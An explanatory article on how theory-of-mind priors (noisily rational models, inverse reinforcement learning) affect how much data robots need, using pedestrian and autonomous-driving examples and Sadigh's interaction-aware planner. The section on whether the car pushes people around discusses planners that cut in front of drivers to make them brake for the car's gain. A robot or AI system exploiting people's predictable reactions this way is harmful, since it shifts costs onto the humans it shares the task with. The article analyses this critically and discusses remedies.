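# Theory-of-mind priors in robot learning: how a model of human decision-making changes the data a robot needs

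## What a robot gains by assuming how people decide

Human–robot interaction is the branch of robotics concerned with machines that share a space or a task with people, such as a car merging into traffic or an arm passing a tool across a workbench. Such a machine has to plan around what people will do next, which depends partly on what the machine does. It therefore needs a human model, meaning whatever it uses to predict or simulate a person's actions. An engineer can build one from data alone, by recording what people did in many situations, or can start from an assumption about how people decide and use the data only to fill in the details. The usual assumption, taken from everyday psychology, is that people want things and act more or less sensibly to get them. Psychologists call the ability to explain behaviour by hidden goals and beliefs *theory of mind*, and roboticists have borrowed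 the term for human models that work in a similar way.

An assumption about how people decide is attractive because data from people is scarce. A chess program can quickly generate data by playing against itself, but observing a person takes as long as the behaviour itself, and someone usually has to pay for it. A robot also has to be among people to learn how they respond to it, and it performs poorly at first. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* that poor early performance can put people off the technology or endanger them, and that even a fair comparison of learning methods would mean letting robots fail around real people. Simulation only partly solves this problem, because simulating people already requires a model of how they behave. Researchers are therefore interested in *sample complexity*, the amount of data a method needs to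 reach a given performance.

### Three ways to learn about a person

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A *reward function* gives situations and actions a numerical score, and the agent supposedly tries to maximise that score. A robot car's designer writes its reward function, which gives points for progress along the road and a heavy penalty for a collision. The car then needs a policy that scores well on a road with people on it. Swamy and colleagues distinguish three ways of finding one.

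In *model-free learning* the robot adjusts its policy by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a reward and makes well-rewarded actions more likely. It has no separate model of the person, so wrong assumptions about how people decide cannot mislead it. However, it needs a great many trials, with people present at all of them.

With a *black-box model*, the robot predicts what a person will do without assuming anything about why people act. The engineer collects records of situations and human actions, fits a neural network that maps one to the other, and has the robot plan using the network's predictions. This method treats the person much like the grip of the tyres, as a part of the world with regularities to measure.

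A *theory-of-mind model* explains a person's actions by their goals, beliefs or way of planning, and leaves some parameters to be estimated. In the version that Swamy and colleagues use, the person has a reward function of the form θᵀφ. The designer chooses the features φ, such as distance to other cars and progress along the road, and the weights θ represent how much the person cares about each one. Only θ is unknown. The robot estimates it by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It then predicts what the person will do by solving the person's planning problem with the estimated weights.

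These options also differ in the kind of data they can use. On-policy data comes from the robot's encounters with people while it acts on its current policy. Off-policy data comes from anywhere else, such as recordings of people driving around other people, and is usually cheaper and safer to collect. Its drawback is *covariate shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. A black-box model may predict well on recordings and then fail on the road, because the robot's plans depend on the model and lead into situations that nobody recorded. One wrong prediction takes the robot into an unfamiliar situation, where the next prediction is worse. Swamy and colleagues cite a result that an error rate of ε on test data can grow to order εT² over T steps, so doubling the length of the encounter can quadruple the accumulated error. The standard remedy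 is to alternate between fitting the model and collecting new on-policy data, which is usually more expensive and dangerous than using off-policy data.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, give the rule of thumb that direct imitation of recorded behaviour works when data is abundant and the new situations resemble the old. Otherwise, one needs a method that assumes more about the structure of the policy. Swamy and colleagues tested all three options on a simulated driver, and the theory-of-mind model needed the least data when its assumptions were correct.

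### The noisily rational model

The assumption needs a precise form before a robot can compute with it. Nobody acts perfectly, so a model in which people always take the best action would give probability zero to much of what they do. Most work in this field uses a softer version:

P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a))

Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, including both the immediate reward and what is likely to follow. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all available actions gives probabilities. With only two actions, the formula depends only on the difference in value, Δ, and the probability of taking the first is 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). This is the *noisily rational* model, also called Boltzmann-rational after the same formula in statistical physics. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the modelled person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the better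 action.

In *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, the roboticist Anca Dragan derives this curve from a constraint. An observer knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best available value by some fixed amount on average. Many probability distributions satisfy this constraint, and a cautious observer picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(a) log P(a), because it assumes nothing beyond the constraint. Maximising entropy subject to a fixed average of Q gives log P(a) = βQ(a) + constant, which is the formula above, with β as the multiplier on the constraint. A smaller shortfall corresponds to a larger β.

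Under the formula, the probability of a mistake depends only on how serious it is, with more serious mistakes being rarer. The derivation justifies the formula as a modest guess, but it isn't evidence that human errors follow this pattern.

To learn θ, the robot applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each possible θ. After each observed action, it multiplies that probability by the chance of the action under that θ, then rescales the results to sum to one. Dragan applies the same rule to other kinds of evidence. If a person pushes the robot's arm aside, the robot can treat the push as a noisily rational choice of the corrected motion over the original one. It can likewise treat a press of the stop button as a noisily rational choice of no motion.

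### Where psychologists found the same idea

This way of reasoning originated outside robotics, and developmental psychologists had evidence of something like it in infants. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) proposed that one-year-olds interpret actions by a principle of rational action, which holds that an action serves to reach a goal by the most efficient means the surroundings allow.

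*What should a robot learn from an infant?*, a keynote paper for roboticists by György Gergely, describes one of the experiments behind the proposal. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle, until they lost interest. Then the barrier disappeared. The infants looked longer at the old jump than at a new straight approach, although the jump was more familiar. Psychologists read longer looking as a sign of surprise. For a control group, the barrier had stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump never served any purpose, and these infants looked equally long at both movements. The infants in the main group had seen one kind of movement in one scene, yet they expected a different movement in a new scene, which is the kind of generalization a robot with few observations needs.

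In Gergely and Csibra's account, infants relate an action to a goal and the physical obstacles, without attributing mental states such as beliefs or desires. Liu and Spelke (2016) report that by the age of five children do explain actions by beliefs and desires, assuming that people plan for the greatest benefit at the least cost, but they leave open how this ability originates. The name "theory of mind" therefore somewhat overstates what many robot models contain, since they include goals and costs but no beliefs that could be false.

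Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put the idea into the mathematics that robots now use. They described an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard formalism that lists the possible states, the actions, their effects and their costs. The agent chooses by the softmax rule, with β as the level of determinism. An observer who sees the actions runs Bayes' rule backwards to the goal:

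P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The observer predicts an agent's next action by working out what the agent would do under each possible goal and averaging the results, weighted by the probability of each goal. Baker and colleagues explain that earlier systems for recognising plans either needed the probabilities of actions in advance or had to estimate them from a large set of observed behaviour. One advantage of using a general principle of rational action is that it provides those probabilities even for situations with no recorded behaviour.

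In their first experiment, 16 people watched clips of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, and rated at various points which goal it was heading for. There were 99 clips, and in some of them the wall across the maze had a gap. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated the goal behind the gap as less likely well before the dot turned towards another goal. The model reproduced such judgements closely. The best-fitting version had β = 2 and allowed the agent to change its goal after any step, with probability 0.25.

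The experiment tested how viewers interpret a dot that the experimenters had programmed. It is good evidence about observers but much weaker evidence about the people they observe, because nobody measured whether people move through rooms with β = 2. Swamy and colleagues similarly caution that even if people use a theory of mind on each other, it does not follow that robots should.

### A pedestrian, two paths and a puddle

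A small example shows where the saving in data comes from. A pedestrian approaching a slow delivery robot can walk straight past it or take a wide path, which gives 2 m more clearance but takes 2 s longer. Let θ be the value of one metre of clearance, measured in seconds of walking time. The wide path is then worth 2θ − 2 more than the direct one. Suppose that β = 1 and that θ is initially equally likely to be 0.5 (this person hardly minds the robot) or 2 (this person minds a good deal).

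If θ = 0.5, the wide path is worth −1, and the pedestrian takes it with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. If θ = 2, the wide path is worth +2, and the probability is 0.88. A person who minds is therefore about 3.3 times as likely to take the wide path as one who does not, so by Bayes' rule each wide choice multiplies the odds that the pedestrian minds by about 3.3.

The robot can then predict what this person will do at a different spot, where it has never seen them. A detour there gains 1 m but takes 1.5 s longer, so it is worth θ − 1.5 more than the direct path. The probability that the person takes the detour is 0.27 if θ = 0.5 and 0.62 if θ = 2. The robot's prediction is the average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each value of θ is given what it has learnt so far.

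| Wide choices seen at the first spot | Probability that θ = 2 | Predicted probability of the unseen detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.61 |

A table of observed choices would record "wide" three times out of three for the first spot and nothing for the second. A neural network would output a number for the second spot, but three identical observations would barely constrain that number.

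If a pedestrian's true θ is 2, the model is about as accurate after three observations at the first spot as a table of 27 decisions recorded at the second. Accuracy here is measured by the average squared error of the predicted probability for the new detour. The comparison favors the model because only two values of θ were possible in it, one of them correct. How much each choice reveals about θ also depends on β. At β = 5, a single wide choice would raise the probability of θ = 2 above 0.99, while at β = 0.1, three wide choices would raise it only to 0.61.

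Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) built a full-scale method on this principle in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*. They learnt a cost function over features of the surroundings from observed behaviour, so the predictions carried over to rearranged furniture and to new places. The robot could also weigh its own travel time against the disturbance it caused.

The model misleads the robot if the pedestrian's θ is actually 0.5 and they chose the wide path to avoid a puddle that lay across the direct one on all three occasions. The robot's model has no term for puddles, so the calculation is unchanged and gives a probability of 0.97 to the wrong value of θ. At the second spot, which is dry, the robot predicts the detour with probability 0.61 when the true figure is 0.27. Because every prediction depends on θ, it will be wrong in the same direction wherever it meets this person,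 and further walks past the puddle will only make it more certain of the wrong value. The table has one entry, which is correct for as long as the puddle lasts, and makes no predictions elsewhere. With two recorded decisions at the second spot, the table would already be more accurate there, on average, than the misled model.

The model here is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the real person. The person nearly always goes wide at the first spot and takes the detour 27% of the time at the second. The model can predict rates of 88% and 62%, or 27% at both spots, but neither pair fits the person's behavior, however long the robot watches.

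The missing fact can also be what the person noticed. Banerjee and colleagues describe a simulated driver who has a strong tendency to overlook ice and crosses two icy patches, at the risk of sliding into parked cars. A method that assumes the driver notices everything has to explain that route by what the driver wants. In their experiments, which used only simulated agents, standard inverse reinforcement learning was not guaranteed to recover the behaviour of agents with limited attention.

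An obvious fix is to give the model more possible explanations. Gergely's one-year-olds do this when they see a detour whose cause is out of sight, inferring a hidden obstacle that would make it sensible. Baker and colleagues likewise tried models with changing goals and with errands on the way, because a model with one fixed goal can explain an odd route only by a low β. A richer model needs much more data, though. If the pedestrian model allows a one-in-ten chance of an unseen puddle that makes the wide path certain, three wide choices raise the probability of θ = 2 to 0.86, compared with 0.97 in the simpler model. After twenty in a row, it falls to 0.63 as the puddle becomes a more likely explanation, because a pedestrian who merely liked clearance would probably have gone straight once or twice by then.

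### Bias, variance and how firmly to hold the assumption

Statisticians call this the trade-off between bias and variance. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging a method's predictions over many possible data sets, and it comes from what the method cannot represent. *Variance* is how much the predictions differ from one data set to another. Average squared error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance and the randomness that no method could remove. A strong assumption reduces variance because it leaves only a few parameters to estimate, which takes few observations, but it adds bias to the extent that it is false. More data reduces variance but does not remove bias built into the form of the model.

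The clearest demonstration with real people comes from choices between gambles, which Ho and Griffiths (2021) review for engineers in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. The task is to predict how often people prefer one gamble to another, given the pay-offs and their probabilities. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning beat the psychological theories. Researchers then collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, and an unconstrained neural network trained on all of them outperformed every existing theory. But a model that mixed the classic theories matched the network and reached high accuracy with far less data.

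The amount of data needed to outperform theory depended on the quality of the theories and on the learning method. The gambles were shown on a screen and did not react to the person choosing. The test problems were also of the same general kind as the training problems, which favours methods that learn from data alone. Ho and Griffiths say that the assumption of human rationality is false, and they document decades of experiments against it. They still value it because, given a person's utilities, it can be used to predict that person's choices in any new situation, whereas a catalogue of known biases gives little guidance on which of them will operate in a setting that nobody has studied.

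So the engineer has to decide how firmly to build in the assumption. A *prior* is whatever a learner assumes before it sees data. The pedestrian example used two priors. Three observations were enough to overturn the even odds on θ, but no observation could change the formula θ × metres − seconds. The formula is a *hard* prior, a fixed form of model within which all the learning takes place. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the general strategy of restricting the policies a program can learn to those that solve some planning problem. If the real person's policy lies outside that set, the program returns the nearest policy inside it.

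A *soft* prior is a starting estimate that data can override. The robot could treat the model's 0.61 for the unseen detour as worth ten observations. If the person then takes the detour on 27 of the next 100 occasions, the estimate becomes (6.1 + 27)/110, or 0.30, which is close to the true rate despite the puddle. Swamy and colleagues hoped for hybrids like this, which would use theory-of-mind assumptions while data is scarce and be flexible once there is enough. But someone has to choose how much weight the prior gets. If the robot had treated the model's figure as worth a thousand observations, the same hundred decisions would have lowered the estimate only to 0.58.

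## A driving planner that counts on the other driver's response

The delivery robot in the pedestrian example only had to predict where someone would walk. A car changing lanes in dense traffic also affects the behavior it is predicting, because the driver beside it may brake or hold their speed depending on what the car does. Planners for autonomous cars usually ignored this effect. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes them as assuming that other drivers would keep a constant speed, follow one of a set of known paths or deviate within fixed bounds, and then planning to stay out of their way. A car that plans this way may wait indefinitely for a gap in dense traffic.

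*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) replaced the moving obstacle with a driver who has a reward function and adjusts to the car. The form of that driver's decision-making is a hard prior in the sense of the last section, so data sets only the weights in the reward function.

### Planning through the response

Let x be the current positions and speeds, u_R the car's steering and acceleration over the next few time steps, and u_H the human driver's. R_R and R_H are their rewards summed over those steps. The planner solves one problem inside another:

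u_H\*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R\* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(u_R))

The first line gives the human's best response to each plan the car might choose. The second gives the car's best plan, taking that response into account. The car carries out only the first step of its plan, observes what happens, and plans again.

A more symmetrical model would treat the interaction as a game in which each driver reasons about the other. Sadigh rejects this partly because the computation is prohibitive and partly because people don't solve games in everyday tasks. A game can also have several equilibria, with no obvious way to choose among them. In the nested version, the car leads and the human follows, which economists call a Stackelberg game.

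The planner assumes that the other driver knows the car's plan. Sadigh starts from a driver who extrapolates the car's recent movements, then treats that extrapolation as equal to the car's actual plan because the horizon is short. Swamy and colleagues call this assumption "very strong", since it amounts to a human who can read the robot's mind. If the car plans to drift left one second from now, the modelled driver can start braking at once, while a real driver has nothing to react to yet. Replanning at every step limits the effect of this error, because the car soon observes that the driver has not braked. Sadigh accepts that the model would fail with an adversarial driver but defends it as good enough for ordinary traffic.

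To improve a plan, the car needs to know how its reward changes with its actions, including the part that passes through the human:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(du_H\*/du_R)

The difficult term is du_H\*/du_R, the slope of the response, because u_H\* is itself the result of an optimisation and has no formula. Implicit differentiation gets around this. At the human's best response, a small change in u_H brings no gain, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. That must stay true when the car changes its plan and the human readjusts. Differentiating the condition with respect to u_R gives

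(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(du_H\*/du_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

and therefore

du_H\*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

The planner computes the slope from second derivatives of the human's reward, so it doesn't have to solve the human's problem again for every small change to its own plan. The method needs a smooth reward, and it finds the best plan near its starting point, which may not be the best overall.

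### A merge in one dimension

Suppose that the human chooses only a speed h and the car chooses only how far to intrude into the human's lane, m. The human prefers speed v, but would have to slow to v − m to keep a comfortable distance:

R_H = −(h − v)² − (h − v + m)²

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h = v − m/2, a compromise between the two speeds, so each unit of intrusion slows the human by half a unit. The slope formula gives the same rate. The second derivative in h is −4 and the mixed derivative is −2, so dh/dm = −(−2)/(−4) = −1/2.

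Now give the car a reward of 2 for each unit by which the human slows, since that opens a gap, and a cost of m²/2 for the risk of intruding:

R_R = 2(v − h) − m²/2

When the planner counts the human's response, the slope of the car's reward is 1 − m, so the car intrudes by one unit, the human slows by half a unit and the car's reward is 0.5. A planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle sets dh/dm to zero. Its slope is then −m, so it predicts that any intrusion will lower its reward, and it stays in its lane. More computing time would not help it find the merge, because merging never raises the reward in its model. Sadigh and colleagues illustrate the same contrast in their driving simulation, where the obstacle planner merges behind the human and the planner that counts the response merges ahead, expecting the human to brake.

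The gain depends on the driver responding roughly as predicted. If a distracted driver gives the second term of R_H a weight k instead of 1, the response becomes h = v − mk/(1 + k). At k = 0.1, a full unit of intrusion slows this driver by only 0.09, and the car's reward is −0.32 instead of the expected 0.5. The car breaks even at k = 1/3, where the driver responds half as strongly as the model predicts. A cautious obstacle planner would have had a reward of zero with either driver.

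### Ten drivers in a simulator

The real planner needed a human reward with more terms, so Sadigh used a weighted sum of features for the edges of the road, the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading and closeness to the other car. The data came from one person driving in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed fixed routes. Inverse reinforcement learning chose the weights that made this person's driving most probable under the noisily rational model. When planning, the car used these weights to predict every human driver, but it dropped the noise and used only the most probable response.

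To test the planner, Sadigh recruited ten licensed drivers with at least two years' experience and gave them a steering wheel, pedals and an overhead view of the road. In the control runs, the autonomous car had a reward much like the human driver's, for making progress without collisions. In the experimental runs, it was also rewarded for affecting the human driver in a particular way.

| Effect rewarded | What the car did | Result compared with the control runs |
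|---|---|---|
| Human slows down | Merged in front | Lower squared speed, F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Human moves left, or right | Occupied two lanes | Further left (p < 0.0001), or further right (p < 0.001) |
| Human crosses the intersection first | Backed up slightly | More people crossed first, χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

The optimisation produced the backing up, which nobody had programmed as a signal, because the modelled human would go first if the car was further from the crossing. The real drivers moved in the intended direction in all three scenarios, though less precisely than a simulated driver that matched the model exactly.

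These results with real people show that a reward learnt from one driver can be good enough to influence ten others. They don't show how much data the assumption saved, because the conditions differed in the car's goal and used the same kind of human model. The large numbers in brackets also reflect repeated measurements of the same ten people, so they are weak evidence about drivers in general. Some of these effects may also be easy to produce with a poor model. Swamy and colleagues tried a similar task, in which the robot came up behind a human driver and had to get them to move out of its lane, and realised that most wrong predictions would still lead to the correct plan. So they designed a harder merge for their comparison with black-box learning.

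*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a later version of this work, reports that planning with the person's predicted response was more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle. It also addresses the distracted driver by having the car keep a probability for each of a few possible human rewards and update it by Bayes' rule as the person reacts. The car's own reward includes a bonus for any expected fall in entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the last section, which gives it an incentive to test how people react.

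In the one-dimensional merge, a nudge of m = 0.2 lowers the car's reward by at most 0.02. An attentive driver slows by 0.1 in response and a distracted one by less than 0.02, so the car can tell which driver it faces before committing to the merge. In the simulations and user study, such probing identified drivers' internal states more accurately than passive observation. The car's candidate driver models must still include the right kind of driver. Sadigh also devised a search for human actions that stay within a set distance of the learnt reward but could lead to a collision, and found such actions in a driving example.

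### Drivers who are kind and partners who are cautious

The 2016 model has a selfish driver, who makes room only to avoid a collision or some other cost. Many drivers slow down to let someone in when they could easily have closed the gap. Psychologists describe such preferences by *social value orientation*, which they measure by asking people to divide resources between themselves and others. Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, write it as an angle φ:

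U_total = cos(φ) U_self + sin(φ) U_other

When φ is 0°, a driver cares only about their own outcome, at 90° only about the other driver's, and at 45° about both equally. Suppose that yielding lowers a driver's own reward by 1 unit and raises the merging driver's by 2. The driver prefers to yield when 2 sin φ exceeds cos φ, which happens above about 27°. In the same gap, a 45° driver would therefore yield and a selfish driver would not, so a planner that assumes one fixed reward for everyone would be wrong about one of them.

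The angle adds only one parameter per driver, so a car can estimate it from little data. With the noisily rational model at β = 1, the selfish driver yields with probability 0.27 and the 45° driver with probability 0.67. Observing one yield therefore multiplies the odds that the driver is the 45° driver rather than the selfish one by 2.5. But the robot can mistake the cause of a yield, as with the pedestrian's puddle. If a driver yields only for fear of scratching a new car, the robot will overestimate the driver's kindness.

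Schwarting and colleagues applied the idea to traffic in 2019. According to *RACE-SM* (2024), they used it in a game-theoretic method both to control an autonomous car and to estimate what human drivers intended. Sun and colleagues also found evidence from real roads that drivers take each other into account. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), they showed that a term for courtesy helped to explain how people drove in NGSIM, a set of recorded human driving trajectories. Unlike the simulator study, this tests the human model on people reacting to other people rather than to an experimenter's robot.

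The model needs a different change to account for caution towards risk. Suppose that a person can have 20 points for certain or a 60% chance of 40, which is worth 24 on average. If the robot values the options by their average points, lowering β in the noisily rational model can raise the predicted probability of choosing the certain 20 to one half, but no higher. A robot that watches people choose the safe option nine times out of ten will therefore conclude that they choose at random, although they are highly predictable.

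A risk-aware model changes the values before applying the formula. In prospect theory, the best-known account of this kind in behavioural economics, people value gains and losses along a curve and give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. Valuing points at their square root is enough to reverse the ranking in the example, making the certain option worth 4.5 and the gamble 3.8.

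*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon et al., 2020) compared a risk-aware model of people with a noisily rational one in a task where people stacked cups with a robot. They could build a stable tower for a guaranteed reward or an unstable one that was better on average, and participants in the online study overwhelmingly chose the stable one. The logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predictions and choices, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions where lower is better, was −8.7 for the risk-aware model and −1.3 for the noisily rational one. A robot with the noisily rational model expected the wrong tower, got in the person's way and had to replan. This is good evidence for the risk-aware model, but the task was built to bring out caution, and the study doesn't establish how often ordinary driving involves choices of that kind.

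### What later driving research kept

Researchers have mostly kept the assumption that drivers have rewards with unknown parameters, but have changed how the car computes its plan. Crosato and colleagues object that game-theoretic controllers need long, complex computations to find an equilibrium. Like *RACE-SM*, they used reinforcement learning, so the car does most of its computing during training, and they included social value orientation in the car's own reward. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) stays closer to the 2016 model of the human. It gives each driver a personal reward and a hidden social value orientation, which weighs that reward against the average reward of the neighbouring vehicles. This extends the model beyond a single human driver. Sadigh considered the restriction to one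 driver an even bigger limitation than the simple simulator.

*Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines how a car can infer whether another driver intends to yield, drawing on research on social value orientation. Banerjee and colleagues, whose simulated driver overlooked patches of ice, kept inverse planning but dropped the assumption that drivers notice everything. The 2016 planner's assumptions that all drivers share one reward and that the human knows the car's plan have held up worst. Much of this work also no longer assumes that drivers are selfish, but it still assumes that they seek reward.

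### Whether the car pushes people around

A planner that benefits from other people's reactions has an incentive to provoke them. The simulator study explicitly rewarded the car for slowing someone down, but the incentive can arise without such a reward. Sadigh and colleagues also describe the car merging in front of a human to reach its own goal faster. In the one-dimensional merge, the car isn't rewarded for inconveniencing the driver, yet the driver's reward falls from 0 to −0.5 while the car's rises by the same amount. Better prediction makes the problem worse, since a car that can predict which drivers will brake can choose to cut in on them.

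Sun and colleagues reply that the designer can put courtesy in the car's reward. In the example, the driver loses m²/2 from an intrusion of m. If the car subtracts λ times that loss from its own reward, its best intrusion falls from 1 to 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, it intrudes by half a unit, which cuts the driver's loss by three quarters, from 0.5 to 0.125, and the car's gain by only a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.375. A social value orientation φ of 45° gives the same result, since λ = tan φ. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses this form for the car's objective and limits φ to between 0° and 45°, so the car never gives the other driver's interests more weight than its own.

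Always deferring to other drivers also has drawbacks, because they may take advantage of it. *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations* reports a simulator experiment in which people under time pressure were significantly more willing to merge into a gap in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human driver. The researchers had expected drivers to exploit the defensive programming of such vehicles. The finding also raises a problem for the planner's model of human drivers, because a reward learnt from people driving among people may not carry over to people who know they are facing a machine.

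Courtesy is therefore a reasonable answer, but the car has to measure the inconvenience with the same human model it uses to predict the braking. Suppose the driver minds everything in R_H three times as much as the model specifies. At λ = 1, the car intrudes by half a unit, and the driver's true loss is 0.375, as large as the car's gain. With the correct figure, the car would have intruded by only a quarter of a unit. The car cannot detect this mistake by watching the driver brake, because multiplying R_H by three leaves the best response at v − m/2. If the driver is noisily rational, tripling R_H makes their choices more consistent, but so would a larger β, so the car cannot tell from the driving alone whether this person minds more or makes fewer mistakes.

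## Three ways of learning about a driver, compared

Swamy and colleagues directly measured how much data a reward-based model of the driver saves, which the simulator study in the last section left open. They gave a robot car several ways of learning about one simulated driver, varied the amount of data, and compared the rewards the car then earned.

The two versions of their paper report different experiments and reach different conclusions. In the January 2019 version, the car comes up behind the driver, and a black-box network with enough data outperforms the theory-of-mind model if the driver departs far enough from the model's assumptions. In a later revision, the car has to merge ahead of the driver, and the network never outperforms the model. Swamy and colleagues wrote in a March 2019 abstract that black-box approaches "eventually dominate", but this refers to the earlier experiments.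 The researchers still expect that result to hold on average in other settings.

### The driver and the learners

The simulated driver controls a car's acceleration and turning rate. It plans five steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. Each time, it chooses the plan that minimises a weighted sum of five penalties: for being close to the robot, being close to the edge of a lane, making little progress, accelerating or turning too hard, and leaving the road. The researchers adjusted the weights by hand until the driving looked natural. The driver also has access to the robot's plan, which is the mind-reading assumption from the last section.

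The theory-of-mind learner starts with the same five costs, planning method and look-ahead, and lacks only the weights. It estimates them by inverse reinforcement learning from recordings of the driver reacting to another vehicle, then plans with the nested method. On real roads, it would instead use recordings of people driving among other people.

The black-box learner uses a neural network with three layers of 128 units. It predicts the driver's plan from the recent movements of both cars, their current states and the robot's plan. The robot searches for its own plan in the same way as before, so only the source of the predictions differs. Because the robot's plan is an input, the network can in principle represent a driver who reacts to it, but whether it does depends on the training data.

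The off-policy network trains on the same recordings as the theory-of-mind learner. The on-policy network alternates between fitting the data collected so far and collecting more from encounters between the robot and the driver. The revision adds an idealised network, which trains on data from a robot that already follows the best policy for this driver. An engineer would have to solve the problem first to collect such data, but it shows how well the network can do when its training set contains the right experiences.

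The model-free learner uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO runs the current policy, estimates which changes to it would raise the reward, and limits the size of each change. The simulated driver reacts to the robot's plan, but PPO makes no explicit plan, so the researchers let the driver predict the robot's actions from its policy.

### Coming up behind the driver

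In the January 2019 task, the robot starts behind the driver. Its reward resembles the driver's, except that progress counts ten times as much. Braking behind the driver slows the robot, and swinging far out to overtake lowers its reward because it leaves the centre of the lane. The best plan is to drive up and get the driver to make room, while moving only slightly off centre. Swamy and colleagues chose the task because the robot does well only if it can account for its own influence on the driver. They don't recommend driving this way on real roads.

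The theory-of-mind learner earned the highest reward and needed the least data. It typically converged after about 250 samples, and it could then get the driver to leave the centre lane while keeping an almost straight course itself. The off-policy network trained on the same recordings and never learned to pass. The on-policy network learned to pass by switching lanes and earned almost as much reward as the theory-of-mind learner, but it needed about a hundred times as much data, all of it from encounters with a robot that was still learning.

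Even with that much data, the on-policy network fell slightly short. Swamy and colleagues suggest that repeated fitting makes the network accurate about the encounters the robot produces. But to find the best plan, the planner has to compare those encounters with others, including better ones the robot has never tried, and the network may predict those wrongly. The robot can therefore settle on a plan that fits all its data but isn't the best.

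PPO needed several orders of magnitude more data than the on-policy network and still earned less reward. One disadvantage was that it had to learn how cars move, while the other learners had this information from the start. Practice on an empty road did not help much, because the robot did no better than before once the driver appeared. Phasing out the solitary practice gradually did not help either, and neither did using a driver who did not know the robot's plan. The researchers picked PPO as a common baseline, knowing that more data-efficient algorithms existed, so this gap is weak evidence of how well the best model-free methods would do.

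The theory-of-mind learner unsurprisingly did best, since it started with the same way of reasoning as the simulated driver and only had to estimate a few numbers. The result is useful because it shows how much less data such a learner needs under ideal conditions, and that recordings alone were enough to achieve this reduction.

### Seven drivers who break the assumptions

To find out how quickly the advantage disappears, the researchers changed the simulated driver in seven ways but left the theory-of-mind learner's assumptions the same. Each change was meant to resemble a mistake an engineer might make about real people. They dropped PPO because it was so far behind, and compared only the theory-of-mind learner and the on-policy network.

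| Simulated driver | Difference from the theory-of-mind model | Outcome when the robot came from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in its blind spots | Theory of mind ahead |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the robot angles slightly towards its lane | Theory of mind ahead |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spots | Theory of mind ahead |
| Bounded controls | Has half the limits on acceleration and turning | Theory of mind ahead, with lower rewards for both |
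| Uneven distance | Minds closeness more in some directions than in others | Network ahead after about 900 samples |
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead | Network ahead after about 500 samples |
| Panicking | Has the halved limits, and stops at once if a car is less than two car lengths behind | Network far ahead |

The top three rows are weak evidence that the theory-of-mind model works despite mistakes. As Swamy and colleagues explain, a robot that approaches from behind is rarely in the driver's blind spot, so it makes little difference whether the driver can see into it or minds having a car there. The lane-prediction driver reacts to a robot that turns towards its lane, but the two cars already share a lane at the start. These drivers behaved almost exactly like the original one in this task. The driver with bounded controls is a better test because it did behave differently, and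 the theory-of-mind learner kept its lead.

The short-sighted driver shows the effect of a wrong assumption most clearly. With no data, both robots drove straight ahead into the other car. At 250 samples, the theory-of-mind robot had learned to change lanes and get past, while the network's robot still hit the driver. At 2,500 samples, the theory-of-mind robot behaved much as before, but the network's robot had learned that it could stay in the shared lane and push the driver out of it. The theory-of-mind model cannot represent a driver who plans only one step ahead, whatever its weights, so more data could not remove this bias, which the first section describes. The network also caught up much sooner than the hundredfold figure would suggest, settling at around 1,000 samples, four times as many as the theory-of-mind learner.

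The panicking driver departed furthest from the theory-of-mind assumptions. The researchers describe an inexperienced driver who loses their nerve when another car comes close and stops in the road. With the most data, the theory-of-mind robot barely got around the stationary car, while the network's robot changed lanes and passed at full speed. However carefully the modelled driver weighed its options, it would never stop abruptly in front of an approaching car, so the theory-of-mind robot could not anticipate the stop. A real car with this human model would perform worst around nervous beginners.

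### Merging ahead of the driver

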